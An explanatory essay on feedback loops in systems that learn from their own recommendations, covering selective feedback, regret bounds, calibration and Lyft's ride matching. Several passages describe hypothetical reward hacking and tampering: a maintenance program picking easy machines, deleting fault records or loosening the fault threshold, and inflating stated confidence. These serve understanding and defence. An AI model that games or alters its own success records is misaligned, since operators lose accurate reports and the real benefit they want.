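# AI systems that learn from the outcomes of their own recommendations, and the risk that they optimise for reported success

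## How the outcome of a recommendation changes the system that made it

Many computer systems recommend an action and leave a person or another program to carry it out. A credit model recommends that a bank approve or refuse a loan, a news site's ranking program picks an article for a reader, and a coding assistant proposes an edit. Some of these systems learn from the results. Their operators log whether the borrower repaid, the reader clicked or the programmer kept the edit, and use the log to change the system, so its later recommendations depend on how earlier ones turned out.

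Learning from outcomes can correct a system's bad advice even when nobody could have specified good advice in advance. But the system's own recommendations help produce the data it learns from. They determine which loans a bank makes and which articles a reader sees, and they sometimes change what happens afterwards. This data therefore mixes facts about the world with the effects of the system's earlier choices, and the recorded figures can improve when nothing else has.

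### One turn of the loop

Each turn of the feedback loop begins when a case arrives, such as an applicant, a patient or a machine. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which the system computes a prediction from some measurable features of the case, and a rule turns that prediction into a decision. The rule is often a threshold, such as "approve if the predicted chance of repayment is high enough".

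When a person makes the final decision, it may differ from the system's recommendation. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that prediction, final decision and outcome should be treated separately. They mention a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes but largely ignored it. Even carefully recorded results from such a trial provide little evidence about the quality of the tool's advice.

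The outcome of a recommendation may come after a delay. The *outcome signal* is whatever the operators record after someone acts on the recommendation and then use to change the system, such as a result, a click or a rating. It reaches the system through a *feedback channel*, which is the whole path from events in the world to the update. That path includes the people who report, the sensors, the logs, the filters that drop some entries and the rule that converts an entry into a score.

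The last step is the update, which can change different parts of the system. The simplest kind adjusts a stated confidence, for example from 90% to 80% for an adviser that has been right four times in five. Where several advisers or models vote, a formula can give more weight to those with better records. Training can alter a neural network's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to favour whatever scored well. A program built on a language model can leave the parameters unchanged and store notes on past cases to look up later. Some systems rewrite their own code. A person can inspect and reverse a change to a confidence figure, but a change to a network's parameters is much harder to interpret, and a change to the code may affect the part that does the scoring.

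Delayed outcomes complicate the update. If outcomes take a month to arrive and the operators update the system every week, the system will have changed several times before the result of a recommendation is known. That result is then no longer *on-policy data*, which is data produced by the same version of the system that is being updated. An update that ignores the difference treats an older version's decisions as the current version's, including decisions the current version would no longer make.

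A feedback loop is not necessarily a defect, and engineers often create one on purpose. Pagan and colleagues, who borrow their vocabulary from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of processes that change over time, care mainly about whether the loop settles in a desirable state. They identify five places where a decision can feed back into the process, a scheme they checked against 27 papers. Lending can involve all five. A refusal may discourage similar people from applying. A loan can change a borrower's actual creditworthiness, or only the credit score that stands in for it. The interest rate can affect whether the borrower repays. And only the loans that the bank grants produce repayment records for retraining.

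### An invented example: which machines to service

Suppose a factory has 200 machines, 100 of them worn and 100 healthy, and its mechanics can service 100 machines a month. An advisory program picks which ones. Success means that a serviced machine gets through the month without a fault. The numbers are invented:

| Type of machine | Success if not serviced | Success if serviced | Gain from servicing |
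|---|---|---|---|
| Worn | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Healthy | 98% | 98% | none |

*Reported success* is success as the feedback channel records it. It is 98% if the program picks the healthy machines and 80% if it picks the worn ones. *Real success* is the improvement that the recommendation caused, by the standard its users care about. By that measure, servicing the worn machines is better, because it leaves the factory with 178 fault-free machines out of 200, compared with 148 if the healthy ones are serviced.

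The conflict is no weaker when the program services a mix of worn and healthy machines. For every ten services it moves from worn machines to healthy ones, the reported success rate rises by 1.8 points and the factory has three fewer fault-free machines. An update rule that favours whichever type has the better record after servicing will keep moving services to healthy machines until the reported rate reaches 98%.

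Statisticians write Y(1) for what would happen to a case with the intervention and Y(0) for what would happen without it. In Liu and colleagues' notation, the gain for machines with features X is the average E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], but the log of serviced machines contains only Y(1). In this example, ranking machines by their risk of failing unserviced happens to pick the worn ones too. But a machine with a cracked frame that succeeds 20% of the time, serviced or not, would top that ranking even though servicing it gains nothing.

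The missing number is hard to get because nobody can both service a machine and leave it alone in the same month. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) uses real data on more than 4,000 maintenance contracts, each of which shows only the breakdowns that followed the level of servicing the machine actually got. The provider may also have serviced failure-prone machines more often, which biases any simple comparison. In the invented factory, if mechanics service only the worn machines, serviced machines succeed 80% of the time and unserviced ones 98%, so servicing appears to do harm. A randomised comparison would remove this bias, but Vanderschueren and colleagues point out that randomising maintenance can be too expensive or impractical. Marketing campaigns are also hard to evaluate from sales alone. *Boosting algorithms for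 uplift modeling* (2018) notes that some customers would have bought without the campaign, and others were about to buy until the campaign annoyed them.

Some institutions have relied on the faulty score. Under the US Job Training Partnership Act, which began in 1982, local training centres could earn budget increases of as much as 20 to 30% for good results. The core measures were participants' employment and wages when they left the programme or 13 weeks later, with no estimate of how they would have fared without it. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) examined the consequences using data from an experiment that randomly assigned applicants to receive the training or not. It found that these short-run measures were only weakly related to long-run gains from the training, and sometimes negatively. One reason it gives is that training can lead people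 on to further schooling, which lowers their earnings now and raises them later.

Critics mainly objected to "cream skimming", in which centres could choose applicants who would help them hit the short-run target instead of those who stood to gain most in the long run. Heckman and colleagues found that the efficiency losses from it were small. Among women, the estimated gain from training was about the same from the 20th to the 90th percentile of earnings, so it mattered little whom a centre picked within that range. This estimate assumes that training leaves people's rank order in earnings unchanged. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, judge such systems as a group more harshly. Most of the evidence they surveyed was of the systems inducing cream skimming and failing to raise the average benefit of taking part. The invented factory is a much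 worse case than the training centres because all of its gain comes from the worn machines. The damage a misdirected score does depends on how the gains are distributed, which a log of outcomes alone does not show.

### Four ways reported success can rise

Suppose the reported success rate for worn machines serviced on the program's recommendation rises from 80% one month to 90% the next. The favourable explanation is that the program gives better advice because it has learned from past faults which part to replace. In that case, worn machines now succeed 90% of the time after a service, and the real gain from servicing has risen from 30 percentage points to 40.

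The reported success rate would also rise if the program, or its operators, changed which cases get scored. If 56 of the 100 services went to healthy machines, the reported rate would rise to 90%, but the real gain would fall from 30 machines to about 13. The rate can also rise with no change in the advice if the log omits machines that mechanics take out of use before the month ends. If that removes eleven of the twenty failures, the log shows 80 successes out of 89, or about 90%.

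The program might also influence the people or conditions that produce the signal. Its monthly notice could tell operators to run serviced machines at half speed, which would prevent faults but halve production. The notice could also be so reassuring that operators stop logging short stoppages. Both are examples of a *performative effect*, the influence of a prediction or recommendation on the outcome it is later judged by. Such effects can be good, since servicing is meant to prevent faults, but they make accuracy weaker evidence of good advice. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always find accurate predictions of social events efficiently, regardless of how the predictions influence the data, and shows that these predictions are often undesirable.

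Finally, the program could alter the record or the scorer. With write access to the maintenance database, it could delete fault entries or raise the level of vibration that counts as a fault. Neither change would affect how the machines run.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. According to McIntyre (2000), the familiar short wording comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997, following Keith Hoskin.

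Goodhart's law covers much of this, but not all of it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, rejects the idea that the field merely restates the law. The field studies how data change after someone puts a model to use, which can happen even when nobody is pursuing a target.

### False lessons and reward hacking

A system can reach a wrong conclusion from data that contains no errors. Suppose each of 25 factories runs its own copy of the program, and each copy begins by servicing two worn machines. The chance that both break down anyway is 4%, so on average this happens in one of the 25 factories. If that copy then stops listing worn machines for service, it will never record another result that could correct its low estimate of how well servicing them works. The estimate has become a *self-confirming weight*, meaning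 a weight or belief that influences decisions so that evidence against it never comes in, or so that it comes true. *Selective feedback* makes this possible, because outcomes are recorded only for recommendations that someone followed, or only for cases that stayed in the data.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small proof that this effect can go as far as the model allows. In loan terms, every applicant in the example would repay. A single feature x is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. The model has one adjustable weight θ, which can range from 0 to B. It estimates the chance of repayment as σ(θx), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the lender accepts everyone whose score θx is at least 0.

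If the lender could see all outcomes, the best weight θ would be 0, because any positive weight makes the model underrate the 90%. But any positive weight also leads the lender to refuse those people. Only the 10% get loans, all of them repay, and retraining on their records raises θ to its maximum, B. This is as far as θ can be from the right answer, and the model now rates most of the good borrowers as badly as it can. No prediction changed anyone's behaviour, and every repayment record was true. The example is extreme, since this model cannot express the fact that everybody repays. It shows that the error can be this large, but not that it usually is.

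Selective feedback is common outside lending. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of bail, where courts learn about re-arrest only for the defendants they release. The paper distinguishes this from the problem that a decision can change the outcome itself. In the factory's log, selective feedback leaves out whole rows, while the second problem leaves out the column for what would have happened otherwise. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) explains that in medicine, treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed, so a model's score on the recorded cases can mislead. The usual remedy for missing rows is *exploration*, which means sometimes choosing an option that does not look best in order to learn its result. If the factory serviced one in every twenty worn machines regardless of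 the estimates, it would eventually find out that it had been unlucky.

A prediction can help to make itself come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank that charges a borrower a higher interest rate because its model rates them as risky. The extra cost then helps to cause a default. Retraining on such cases makes the model overestimate risk, and its measured performance can make it look better than it is.

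Prevention distorts the data in the other direction. If mechanics service every worn machine, the log shows worn machines succeeding 80% of the time, and a model with no column for servicing will treat 80% as the rate they would achieve without it. When the factory cuts its maintenance budget, the true rate falls to 50%, but the model still predicts 80%. It now has a *stale weight*, one learned under conditions that no longer hold. Liu and colleagues cite a court example, called "zombie predictions", in which risk models trained on data from before bail reforms overestimate how dangerous defendants are. A weight can become stale because of an outside change, like a budget cut, or because of the system's own influence. Fybish and Susnjak treat these as separate sources of drift.

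*Reward hacking* is a different kind of failure, in which the system raises its score by behaviour that does not serve the score's purpose. When the system does this by changing the scoring process, its inputs or its record, the behaviour is called *reward tampering*. A program that hacks its reward may have accurate figures for both types of machine, with and without servicing. It could still pick the healthy machines, because the updates favour a high recorded rate and healthy machines score 98%, while worn ones score 80%. Exploration will not fix this, because servicing a few more worn machines only confirms that they score 80%.

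Either failure can lead a program to service healthy machines, so its choices alone don't show which failure is responsible. The program may be misattributing the machines' 98% reported success rate to the service, or its updates may simply favour choices with a high reported success rate. If both programs are given reliable records of unserviced machines, the one designed to estimate the benefit of servicing should switch to worn machines, while the one optimised for reported success would still score higher by servicing healthy ones.

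Both failures can occur without any intent on the system's part. The staff of a training centre may know that they are picking easy cases, but an update rule only adds weight to whatever came before a high score. If the program can delete a fault entry and a high score follows, the rule will strengthen that action as readily as it would strengthen replacing a worn bearing.

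## Weighting advisers by their past results

Instead of relying on one advisory program, the factory could buy several and follow whichever has the best record so far, but this rule can fail badly. Suppose adviser A is right in odd-numbered rounds, adviser B is right in even-numbered ones, and the factory follows B whenever their records are level. The factory follows B in round one and is wrong. A now leads, so the factory follows A in round two and is wrong again. The records are then level, and the cycle repeats. The factory is wrong every time, although each adviser is right half the time. The University of Washington's *Lecture 13* (2025) presents this "follow-the-leader" strategy as a natural first attempt that has essentially no useful guarantee in the worst case.

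### The Hedge update

A better rule keeps a weight for every adviser and picks one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The best-known version is Hedge, from Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1, and after each round the update is

new weight = old weight × exp(η × gain).

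The gain is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and η (eta) is a learning rate that the operators choose. Each success multiplies an adviser's weight by exp(η), so its weight is exp(η × its total successes). With η = 0.5, an adviser with ten more successes than its rival has e⁵ (about 148) times the rival's weight. If these are the only two advisers, the system follows the more successful one more than 99% of the time.

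The relative weight of two advisers depends only on the difference in their number of successes. An adviser with 10 successes in 10 rounds has 148 times the weight of one with none, and the ratio is the same for an adviser with 510 successes in 1,000 rounds and one with 500. The first gap almost certainly reflects a difference in quality, but the second could easily be luck.

Hedge nevertheless guarantees a limit on its *regret*, which is the total gain of the best single adviser minus the system's expected gain. With n advisers and T rounds, the regret is at most ηT + (ln n)/η. The proof uses the sum of all the weights, which starts at n. In each round this sum grows by a factor of at most exp(η × the system's expected gain + η²), so it stays small if the system gains little. But the sum is never smaller than the best adviser's weight, exp(η × that adviser's total gain), so the system must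 gain nearly as much as the best adviser.

A large η makes the system overreact to luck, which adds the ηT term, and a small η makes it slow to drop poor advisers, which adds the (ln n)/η term. The best compromise is η = √((ln n)/T), which limits the regret to at most 2√(T ln n). For ten advisers and 1,000 decisions, this η is about 0.05, so ten extra successes multiply an adviser's weight by only 1.6. With η = 0.5, the guarantee would be almost useless, because it would allow a shortfall of 505 successes in 1,000 decisions.

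### When only the followed adviser gets a score

The Hedge algorithm needs a result for every adviser in every round, which forecasting provides. In the stock-market example in Arora, Hazan and Kale's (2012) survey *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, one day's price movement shows which experts were right, including those nobody followed. But feedback on advice about actions is usually selective, meaning that only the adviser the system followed gets a result.

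*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) adapted the method to this more limited feedback. Its algorithm, EXP3, picks an adviser uniformly at random in a small share γ of rounds, and otherwise picks each adviser with probability proportional to its weight. It updates only the weight of the adviser it followed, and divides the gain by the probability of picking that adviser so that advisers are not penalised for being tried rarely. The random rounds let the algorithm explore, in case an adviser that does badly at first does well later.

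With K advisers, a suitable γ keeps EXP3's expected regret to at most 2.63√(TK ln K). The extra K inside the square root is expensive. For ten advisers, the two formulas give these upper limits on the shortfall against the best adviser, in successes per 100 decisions:

| Number of decisions | Every adviser scored (Hedge) | Only the followed adviser scored (EXP3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 39.9 |
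| 10,000 | 3.0 | 12.6 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Reducing the limit to 10 per 100 takes about 920 decisions with full scoring and about 15,900 without it. These are worst-case figures, and a real system may do much better, but most of the gap between the two figures comes from the missing information. Auer and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm with this limited feedback, some set of options makes the expected regret grow at least in proportion to √(KT).

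### Advice that changes later outcomes

Both guarantees sound stronger than they are because neither requires the outcomes to follow any statistical pattern. They compare the system with each adviser on the outcomes as they arose. In Auer and colleagues' setting, a table fixes the reward of every option at every step before the first decision, so no decision can change a later entry.

Real advice often alters later outcomes. For example, an adviser might recommend running every machine in a factory at full speed. Production is good that month, and the extra wear makes every plan fail the next month. The regret for the second month is zero, because every other adviser's plan would also have failed. But the owners would want to know how the factory would have done if it had followed a different adviser from the start.

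Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, formalised that question. They let the loss in round t depend on the whole history of choices, f(x₁, …, xₜ). Ordinary regret keeps the system's actual history and replaces only the latest choice with an alternative, y. *Policy regret* compares the system's losses with f(y, …, y), the losses it would have had by choosing y all along. The two measures coincide if earlier choices have no effect on later losses. Otherwise, a system can achieve very low ordinary regret by repeating an action that causes high losses in the next round for every option, because the losses it is compared with rise as fast as its own.

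The Hedge inequality still holds when outcomes adapt to the learner's choices, but it no longer measures what most people would take it to measure. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) makes the stronger claim that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation in this setting.

Switching to the better measure does not make the problem solvable in general. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with a simple example. If the system's first choice is y, it suffers a loss of 1 in every later round; otherwise it loses nothing. A system that starts with y with probability p has an expected loss of about pT over T rounds, while starting with another option would have avoided any loss. Learning cannot help, because the damage is already done when the first evidence arrives. The system's ordinary regret is still zero.

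They do have a positive result for cases where losses depend only on the current choice and the previous m choices. The system can repeat each choice for a batch of rounds and pass only the batch's average result to EXP3. The previous choice then affects only the first m rounds of each batch. Policy regret over T decisions grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), which is worse than √T, but the average regret per decision still approaches zero. For ten options and a million decisions, their formula gives batches of about 18 rounds. The theorem applies only if the batches are longer than m rounds, so in this example it would not cover wear that takes 50 rounds to disappear.

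### An adviser the system stops following

Selective feedback can leave a system with a self-confirming weight even when advice has no effect on later outcomes. For example, advisers A and B might have true success rates of 60% and 70%. The system does not know these rates and begins by treating every success rate as equally likely (a Beta(1,1) prior). After s successes and f failures, its estimate for an adviser is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), so both start at 1/2.

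The system tries each adviser once. B fails and its estimate falls to 1/3, while A succeeds and its estimate rises to 2/3. This happens in 18% of cases (0.3 × 0.6). If the system always follows the adviser with the higher estimate, it now follows A and will return to B only if A's estimate falls below 1/3, which requires A's failures to exceed twice its successes plus one. Because A's true success rate is 60%, the chance of this ever happening is only about 4%.

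In the other 96% of cases, the system permanently follows A, the worse adviser, and gets ten fewer successes in every hundred decisions than it would by following B. Its estimate of A's success rate settles near the correct 60%, but its estimate of B's stays too low because it no longer follows B and so gets no new results to correct it.

Trying B in 5% of decisions slowly fixes this. Twenty more trials of B take about 400 decisions. If 14 of them succeed, as expected, B's estimate rises to 15/23, or about 0.65, and overtakes A's. With so few trials, there is still roughly a one-in-four chance that B is not yet ahead. Once the system has switched to B, it would try A in 5% of decisions and lose about five successes per thousand decisions by doing so, compared with the hundred per thousand it was losing before.

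Economists have known about this problem for decades. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define a situation in which each player acts as well as possible given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the game. The players may still be wrong about what would follow from moves that nobody makes, and however often they play, they never see evidence of these errors. The paper also claimed that, under certain conditions, the outcome would still match a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others' actual strategies. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, disproved that theorem with a counterexample and proved a modified version.

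*Self-confirming equilibrium and Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) contrasts this kind of self-sustaining false belief with a policymaker's mistaken belief that leads to a new policy, whose results then provide evidence that the belief was wrong. Similarly, a system that overrates an adviser will follow it, see it fail and lower the estimate, but a system that underrates an adviser will not follow it, so the low estimate goes uncorrected. Over time, the errors that remain in the weights are mostly underestimates.

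Even a seller who behaves optimally can fall into the trap. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, trace this point to Michael Rothschild's work of 1974. Rothschild showed that, with a finite set of prices, a seller who follows the best possible policy is generally not certain to ever learn the true demand. Experiments cost money now, and their benefits come later, when the seller values them less. Beyond some point, remaining ignorant is more profitable than experimenting further. Economists call this *incomplete learning*. Because it can happen under an optimal policy, an untested option is not in itself proof of bad design.

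Harrison and colleagues also show that learning can stop even though every decision produces a result. In one of their examples, the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the seller does not know which. The most profitable price is about 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. But at a price of 1, the probability is 50% in both cases, so neither a sale nor a refusal helps the seller tell which formula is right. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of 2/3, and who always sets the price that looks best for the next customer, will choose 1. The seller's belief and price then never change. Average revenue is 0.50 per customer, whereas a seller who knew the right formula would average 0.54 in the first case or 0.53 in the second.

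The loss per customer in this example is modest but never ends. Harrison and colleagues find that two variants of the policy keep the total expected loss below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive. The key step in their proof shows that a policy avoiding uninformative prices converges on the truth exponentially fast.

### Records that go out of date

A large amount of evidence can also make the system slow to notice a change. Suppose an adviser has 300 successes in 400 decisions, a rate of 75%, and its true success rate then drops to 40%, perhaps because the factory has bought a new type of machine. If the system uses a plain average, its estimate after n more results is about (300 + 0.4n)/(400 + n). The estimate takes 300 more results to fall to 60%, during which the adviser fails about 180 times.

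Hedge has the same inertia because its weights depend on total past gains. If this adviser were 100 successes ahead of a rival that succeeds 70% of the time, it would keep the larger weight for about another 333 decisions.

The usual answer is to discount old results. Suppose each new result reduces the influence of all earlier ones by 2%, so the new estimate is 0.98 × the old estimate + 0.02 × the latest result. After n results the expected estimate is 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.98ⁿ, which falls to 60% after about 28 results instead of 300.

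Discounting older results makes the estimate noisier. In the long run, this discounted average is only as precise as a plain average of about 99 results, even if the adviser has a record of 100,000. For an adviser with a steady success rate of 75%, the discounted average is typically off by about 4 percentage points. A plain average of 400 results is typically off by about 2, and becomes more accurate as results accumulate. If one adviser succeeds 73% of the time and another 70%, discounted averages will keep ranking them in the wrong order about a third of the time, even with plenty of results for both. Operators therefore have to guess how often conditions change before they can choose a discount rate.

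Auer and colleagues also give a version of their guarantee that compares the system with a sequence of options instead of one fixed option. The permitted regret grows like S√(KT ln(KT)), where S is roughly the number of times the sequence switches, or like √(SKT ln(KT)) if the operators can set a limit on S beforehand. The guarantee therefore becomes worthless if the best adviser changes almost every round.

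Discounting old results does not make the system return to an adviser it has stopped following. If old results lose weight only when new ones arrive, B's estimate in the earlier example stays at 1/3. If they lose weight over time, it drifts back towards the initial 1/2, which is still below A's 60%. In either case, the system needs to explore by sometimes following the adviser with the lower estimate.

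An AI agent's memory of a user's preferences can also become outdated. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as "confidently wrong", because it has no uncertainty that would prompt it to ask the user.

### Stated confidence

An adviser's weight determines how often the system follows it. Its stated confidence is the probability it gives that a single recommendation will succeed, which can be wrong even if the weight is right. An adviser is *calibrated* if 80% of the recommendations it makes with 80% confidence succeed, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

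Operators can recalibrate an adviser from its results. They group past recommendations by stated confidence, work out the success rate in each group and use that rate in place of the stated figure. If 160 of 200 recommendations made with 90% confidence succeeded, the system will display 80% the next time the adviser states 90%. When each group has too few results, operators can fit a smooth curve through all the results. Recalibration does not improve the advice itself. An adviser that attaches 70% to everything and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help users tell its good recommendations from its bad ones.

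Selective feedback can make the recalibrated figures misleading. Suppose an adviser makes 1,000 recommendations with 80% confidence. The mechanics follow the 500 that fit what they can hear and see for themselves, and 400 of those succeed. The log covers only those 500, so the adviser looks perfectly calibrated. But perhaps only half of the other 500 would have succeeded, which would make the true rate across all 1,000 65%. If the factory automated the decisions because of the log, it would start acting on the kind of recommendation the mechanics had passed over, for which 80% is too high. Recalibrating on the same log wouldn't help, because the success rate in the log already matches the adviser's stated confidence.

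An adviser's stated confidence can also affect which recommendations people follow. Suppose 70% of an adviser's recommendations would succeed, and the mechanics follow 40% of them when the stated confidence is 70% but 80% of them when it is 90%. Out of 100 recommendations, stating 70% leads to 28 recorded successes and stating 90% leads to 56. An update rule that rewards the number of successes or accepted recommendations will push the stated confidence up without improving the advice.

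Scoring advisers on the probabilities they state removes this particular incentive. One common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over the recommendations that people followed. Lower scores are better. The honest adviser averages 0.21, and the one that inflates its confidence averages 0.25.

This score can mislead when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts, which is called a performative effect. For example, an adviser might state a 90% chance of a sale when the chance is 70%. If the sales team responds by spending more time on that customer, and the extra time raises the chance to 90%, the inflated figure scores well. But the team may have taken that time from other customers and sold no more in total.

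## Lyft's ride matching and the case for learning after deployment

Matching drivers to riders combines two of the difficulties described above. Records go out of date quickly because demand changes by the hour, and each decision affects later ones because a driver who takes a trip finishes it somewhere else. In 2021 the US ride-hailing company Lyft nevertheless adopted a matching program that updates itself every few seconds. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, one of the best examples of a company gaining from a program that learns while in use.

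### What the program learns

A match pairs one rider's request with one available driver. Lyft collects requests for a few seconds and matches the whole batch at once, because immediately sending the nearest driver to each rider can increase the total driving time. Suppose driver A is three minutes from rider 1 and driver B is two minutes away, so Lyft immediately sends B. Rider 2 then requests a car, five minutes from B and ten from A, but only A is left. The two pickups take 12 minutes of driving, when the opposite pairing would have taken 8. To match a batch, Lyft gives every possible pair a weight and chooses the set of pairs with the highest total.

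Engineers used to improve the matching mainly by choosing better weights and filters. The 2021 program learns the weights by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward.

It learns the value of having a driver at a particular place and time, V(s), which is the amount an average driver there will earn over the following hours. In Azagirre and colleagues' example, one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am earns $300 before logging off and another earns $150, so the value is $225. The weight of a match is then

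fare + (1 − p) × (γ^d × V(destination) − V(current place)),

where p is the chance of a cancellation, d is the length of the trip and γ is a discount factor that makes later earnings count for less.

This example uses invented figures and leaves out cancellations and discounting. A driver is in a place with a value of $170. A $25 trip to a suburb with a value of $150 gets a weight of 25 + 150 − 170 = $5. A $20 trip to an airport that is short of drivers, with a value of $180, gets a weight of 20 + 180 − 170 = $30. The program favours the cheaper trip because it leaves the driver better placed for the next one.

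After each round of matching, the program updates its estimates:

new V(current place) = old V(current place) + α × (fare + γ^d × V(destination) − old V(current place)).

With a learning rate α of 0.1, the airport trip raises the estimated value of the driver's starting place from $170 to $173. While a driver has no trip and earns nothing, the estimate for that driver's location falls slightly every four seconds. The program updates these values using its own estimate for the destination rather than the driver's actual earnings by the end of the day. An error in the airport's value therefore spreads to the places where trips to the airport start, until results at the airport correct it.

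This arrangement is less prone to self-confirming weights than the choice between two advisers. If the program underrates a neighbourhood, people there still request rides, and the few drivers nearby should get fares quickly, which raises the estimate. Riders therefore do some of the exploration, as long as the program keeps serving them. Places with very few trips remain a problem. To address this, Lyft builds each estimate from shared components, such as nearby map squares and times of day, so that a trip in one place also informs the estimates for its neighbours.

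The estimates also follow sudden changes. In Miami, driver values rose above the previous week's levels on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce. They fell back to about those levels within days.

### Testing a whole market at once

Companies usually test a change by giving it to a random half of their users. That test would mislead Lyft because both halves share the same drivers. If a new matching method moves drivers to where riders will soon need them, riders in the other half benefit too, and the comparison understates the gain.

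A *switchback experiment* instead turns the new method on and off for the whole market. Azagirre and colleagues describe a simplified version in which the first hour of Monday is randomly assigned one method and the next hour gets the other. Every assignment is reversed the following week, so both methods are tested in each hour of the week. Each region has its own random schedule.

One block's effects carry over into the next. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, explain that a simple nearest-driver method does unusually well just after a switch because the forward-looking method has left drivers in good positions. The forward-looking method, in turn, starts its blocks with badly placed drivers. An analysis that ignores this can severely underestimate the benefit of planning ahead.

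Lyft found that most of its measures took two to three hours to settle after it switched to the new method, so it needed blocks of more than four hours. It also discarded data from around each switch. Hu and Wager prove that, when carryover fades at a steady rate, discarding the early data from each block means that halving the error takes roughly four times as much data instead of at least eight times.

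Lyft ran its experiment for a month across its markets in 2021. The share of requests for which it could not find a driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of completed rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Lyft also estimated that the new method would add more than $30 million a year in revenue. By comparison, *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) puts the typical effect in ride-hailing experiments at 0.5 to 2%.

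These are Lyft's own figures, and nearly all of the paper's authors worked there. The results table gives percentage changes without the underlying rates or margins of error. If 5% of requests had previously found no driver, a 13% reduction would bring that to 4.35%. The revenue figure is less certain than the others because it comes from Lyft's "internal estimation models", which turn the experiment's results into an annual total. Hu and Wager warn that an experiment run in December measures the effect for that December, not necessarily for a whole year.

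The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning continually, because Lyft compared the new program with its old matching method, which didn't use these driver values, rather than with a copy of the new program whose values had stopped updating. Uber uses driver values too, but retrains the model behind them weekly. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* reports a 0.52% rise in driver earnings and a 2.2% fall in rider cancellations in switchback experiments. The two companies started from different methods, so their figures can't show which update schedule is better. But Uber's results suggest that planning ahead can help without an update every few seconds. Continual and batch training can be compared directly, at least in advertising, where *Monolith* (2022) describes a live test of the two on a production model.

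### The argument for never stopping

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, use Lyft as a case study to argue for learning after deployment. Developers usually train a system, fix its *policy* (its rule for choosing actions) and retrain it when performance drops. Behdin and colleagues think this is a mistake in what they call "measurable deployment", where the system cannot reach an optimal policy with its limited capacity and resources, but still receives a reward that shows how well it is doing. No fixed policy it can reach is the best response to every situation it will meet, so a system that stops learning gives up performance it could have had. They accept that some systems can stop learning, such as a checkers program that has solved the game.

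They give four sources of change after deployment:

- **The system's own actions.** Each Lyft match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. A recommender can change its users' preferences.
- **Outside changes in the environment.** Seasons turn, markets shift and hardware wears out.
- **Changing goals.** The people responsible for a system may revise what they want from it, because of a new regulation, for example.
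- **New situations.** The world is more complex than any system within it, so events will occur that no finite training period covered.

They also ran a small simulation in which a program learns to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. In the standard version, copies with a fixed policy eventually did as well as the program that kept learning. When the joint gradually rusted, the fixed copies got worse because they had not learned to push hard enough, while the learner stayed close to its best performance. The pattern held across 30 runs.

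This is good evidence that a fixed policy can become outdated. But the simulator calculates the reward from the pendulum's true angle, speed and applied force, so the program cannot improve its score by making the pendulum look upright when it isn't. The test therefore shows that continued learning helps when the reward is correct, but not what happens when the reward is wrong.

Behdin and colleagues also disagree with ordinary engineering practice less than their title suggests. They concede that periodic retraining can count as continual learning if the system triggers it itself. They object to people deciding when and how it happens, because this limits the system to what those people know. Their third source of change, a change in goals, makes that objection harder to sustain, because a system can adapt to a new goal only after someone has changed the reward. Until then, further learning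 moves it towards the old goal.

### How much a ride can stand for

Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to rewards that "can be trusted", then list click-through rates, revenue and acceptance of suggestions as reliable feedback that many deployed systems already have. This conflates recording feedback accurately with measuring success well. For example, a log can record every click correctly and still be a poor guide to whether readers were glad they clicked.

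A completed ride is a more reliable measure of success than most because it takes a driver's time and a rider's money, whereas a rider can give five stars just to be polite. Riders who pay for trips that never happened have a reason to complain, as do drivers who aren't paid for trips they made. Fraud still occurs, and Lyft has separate algorithms to fight it, but the matching program has few ways to falsify this measure. It pairs riders with drivers, and nothing in the published design lets it create false requests or edit payment records.

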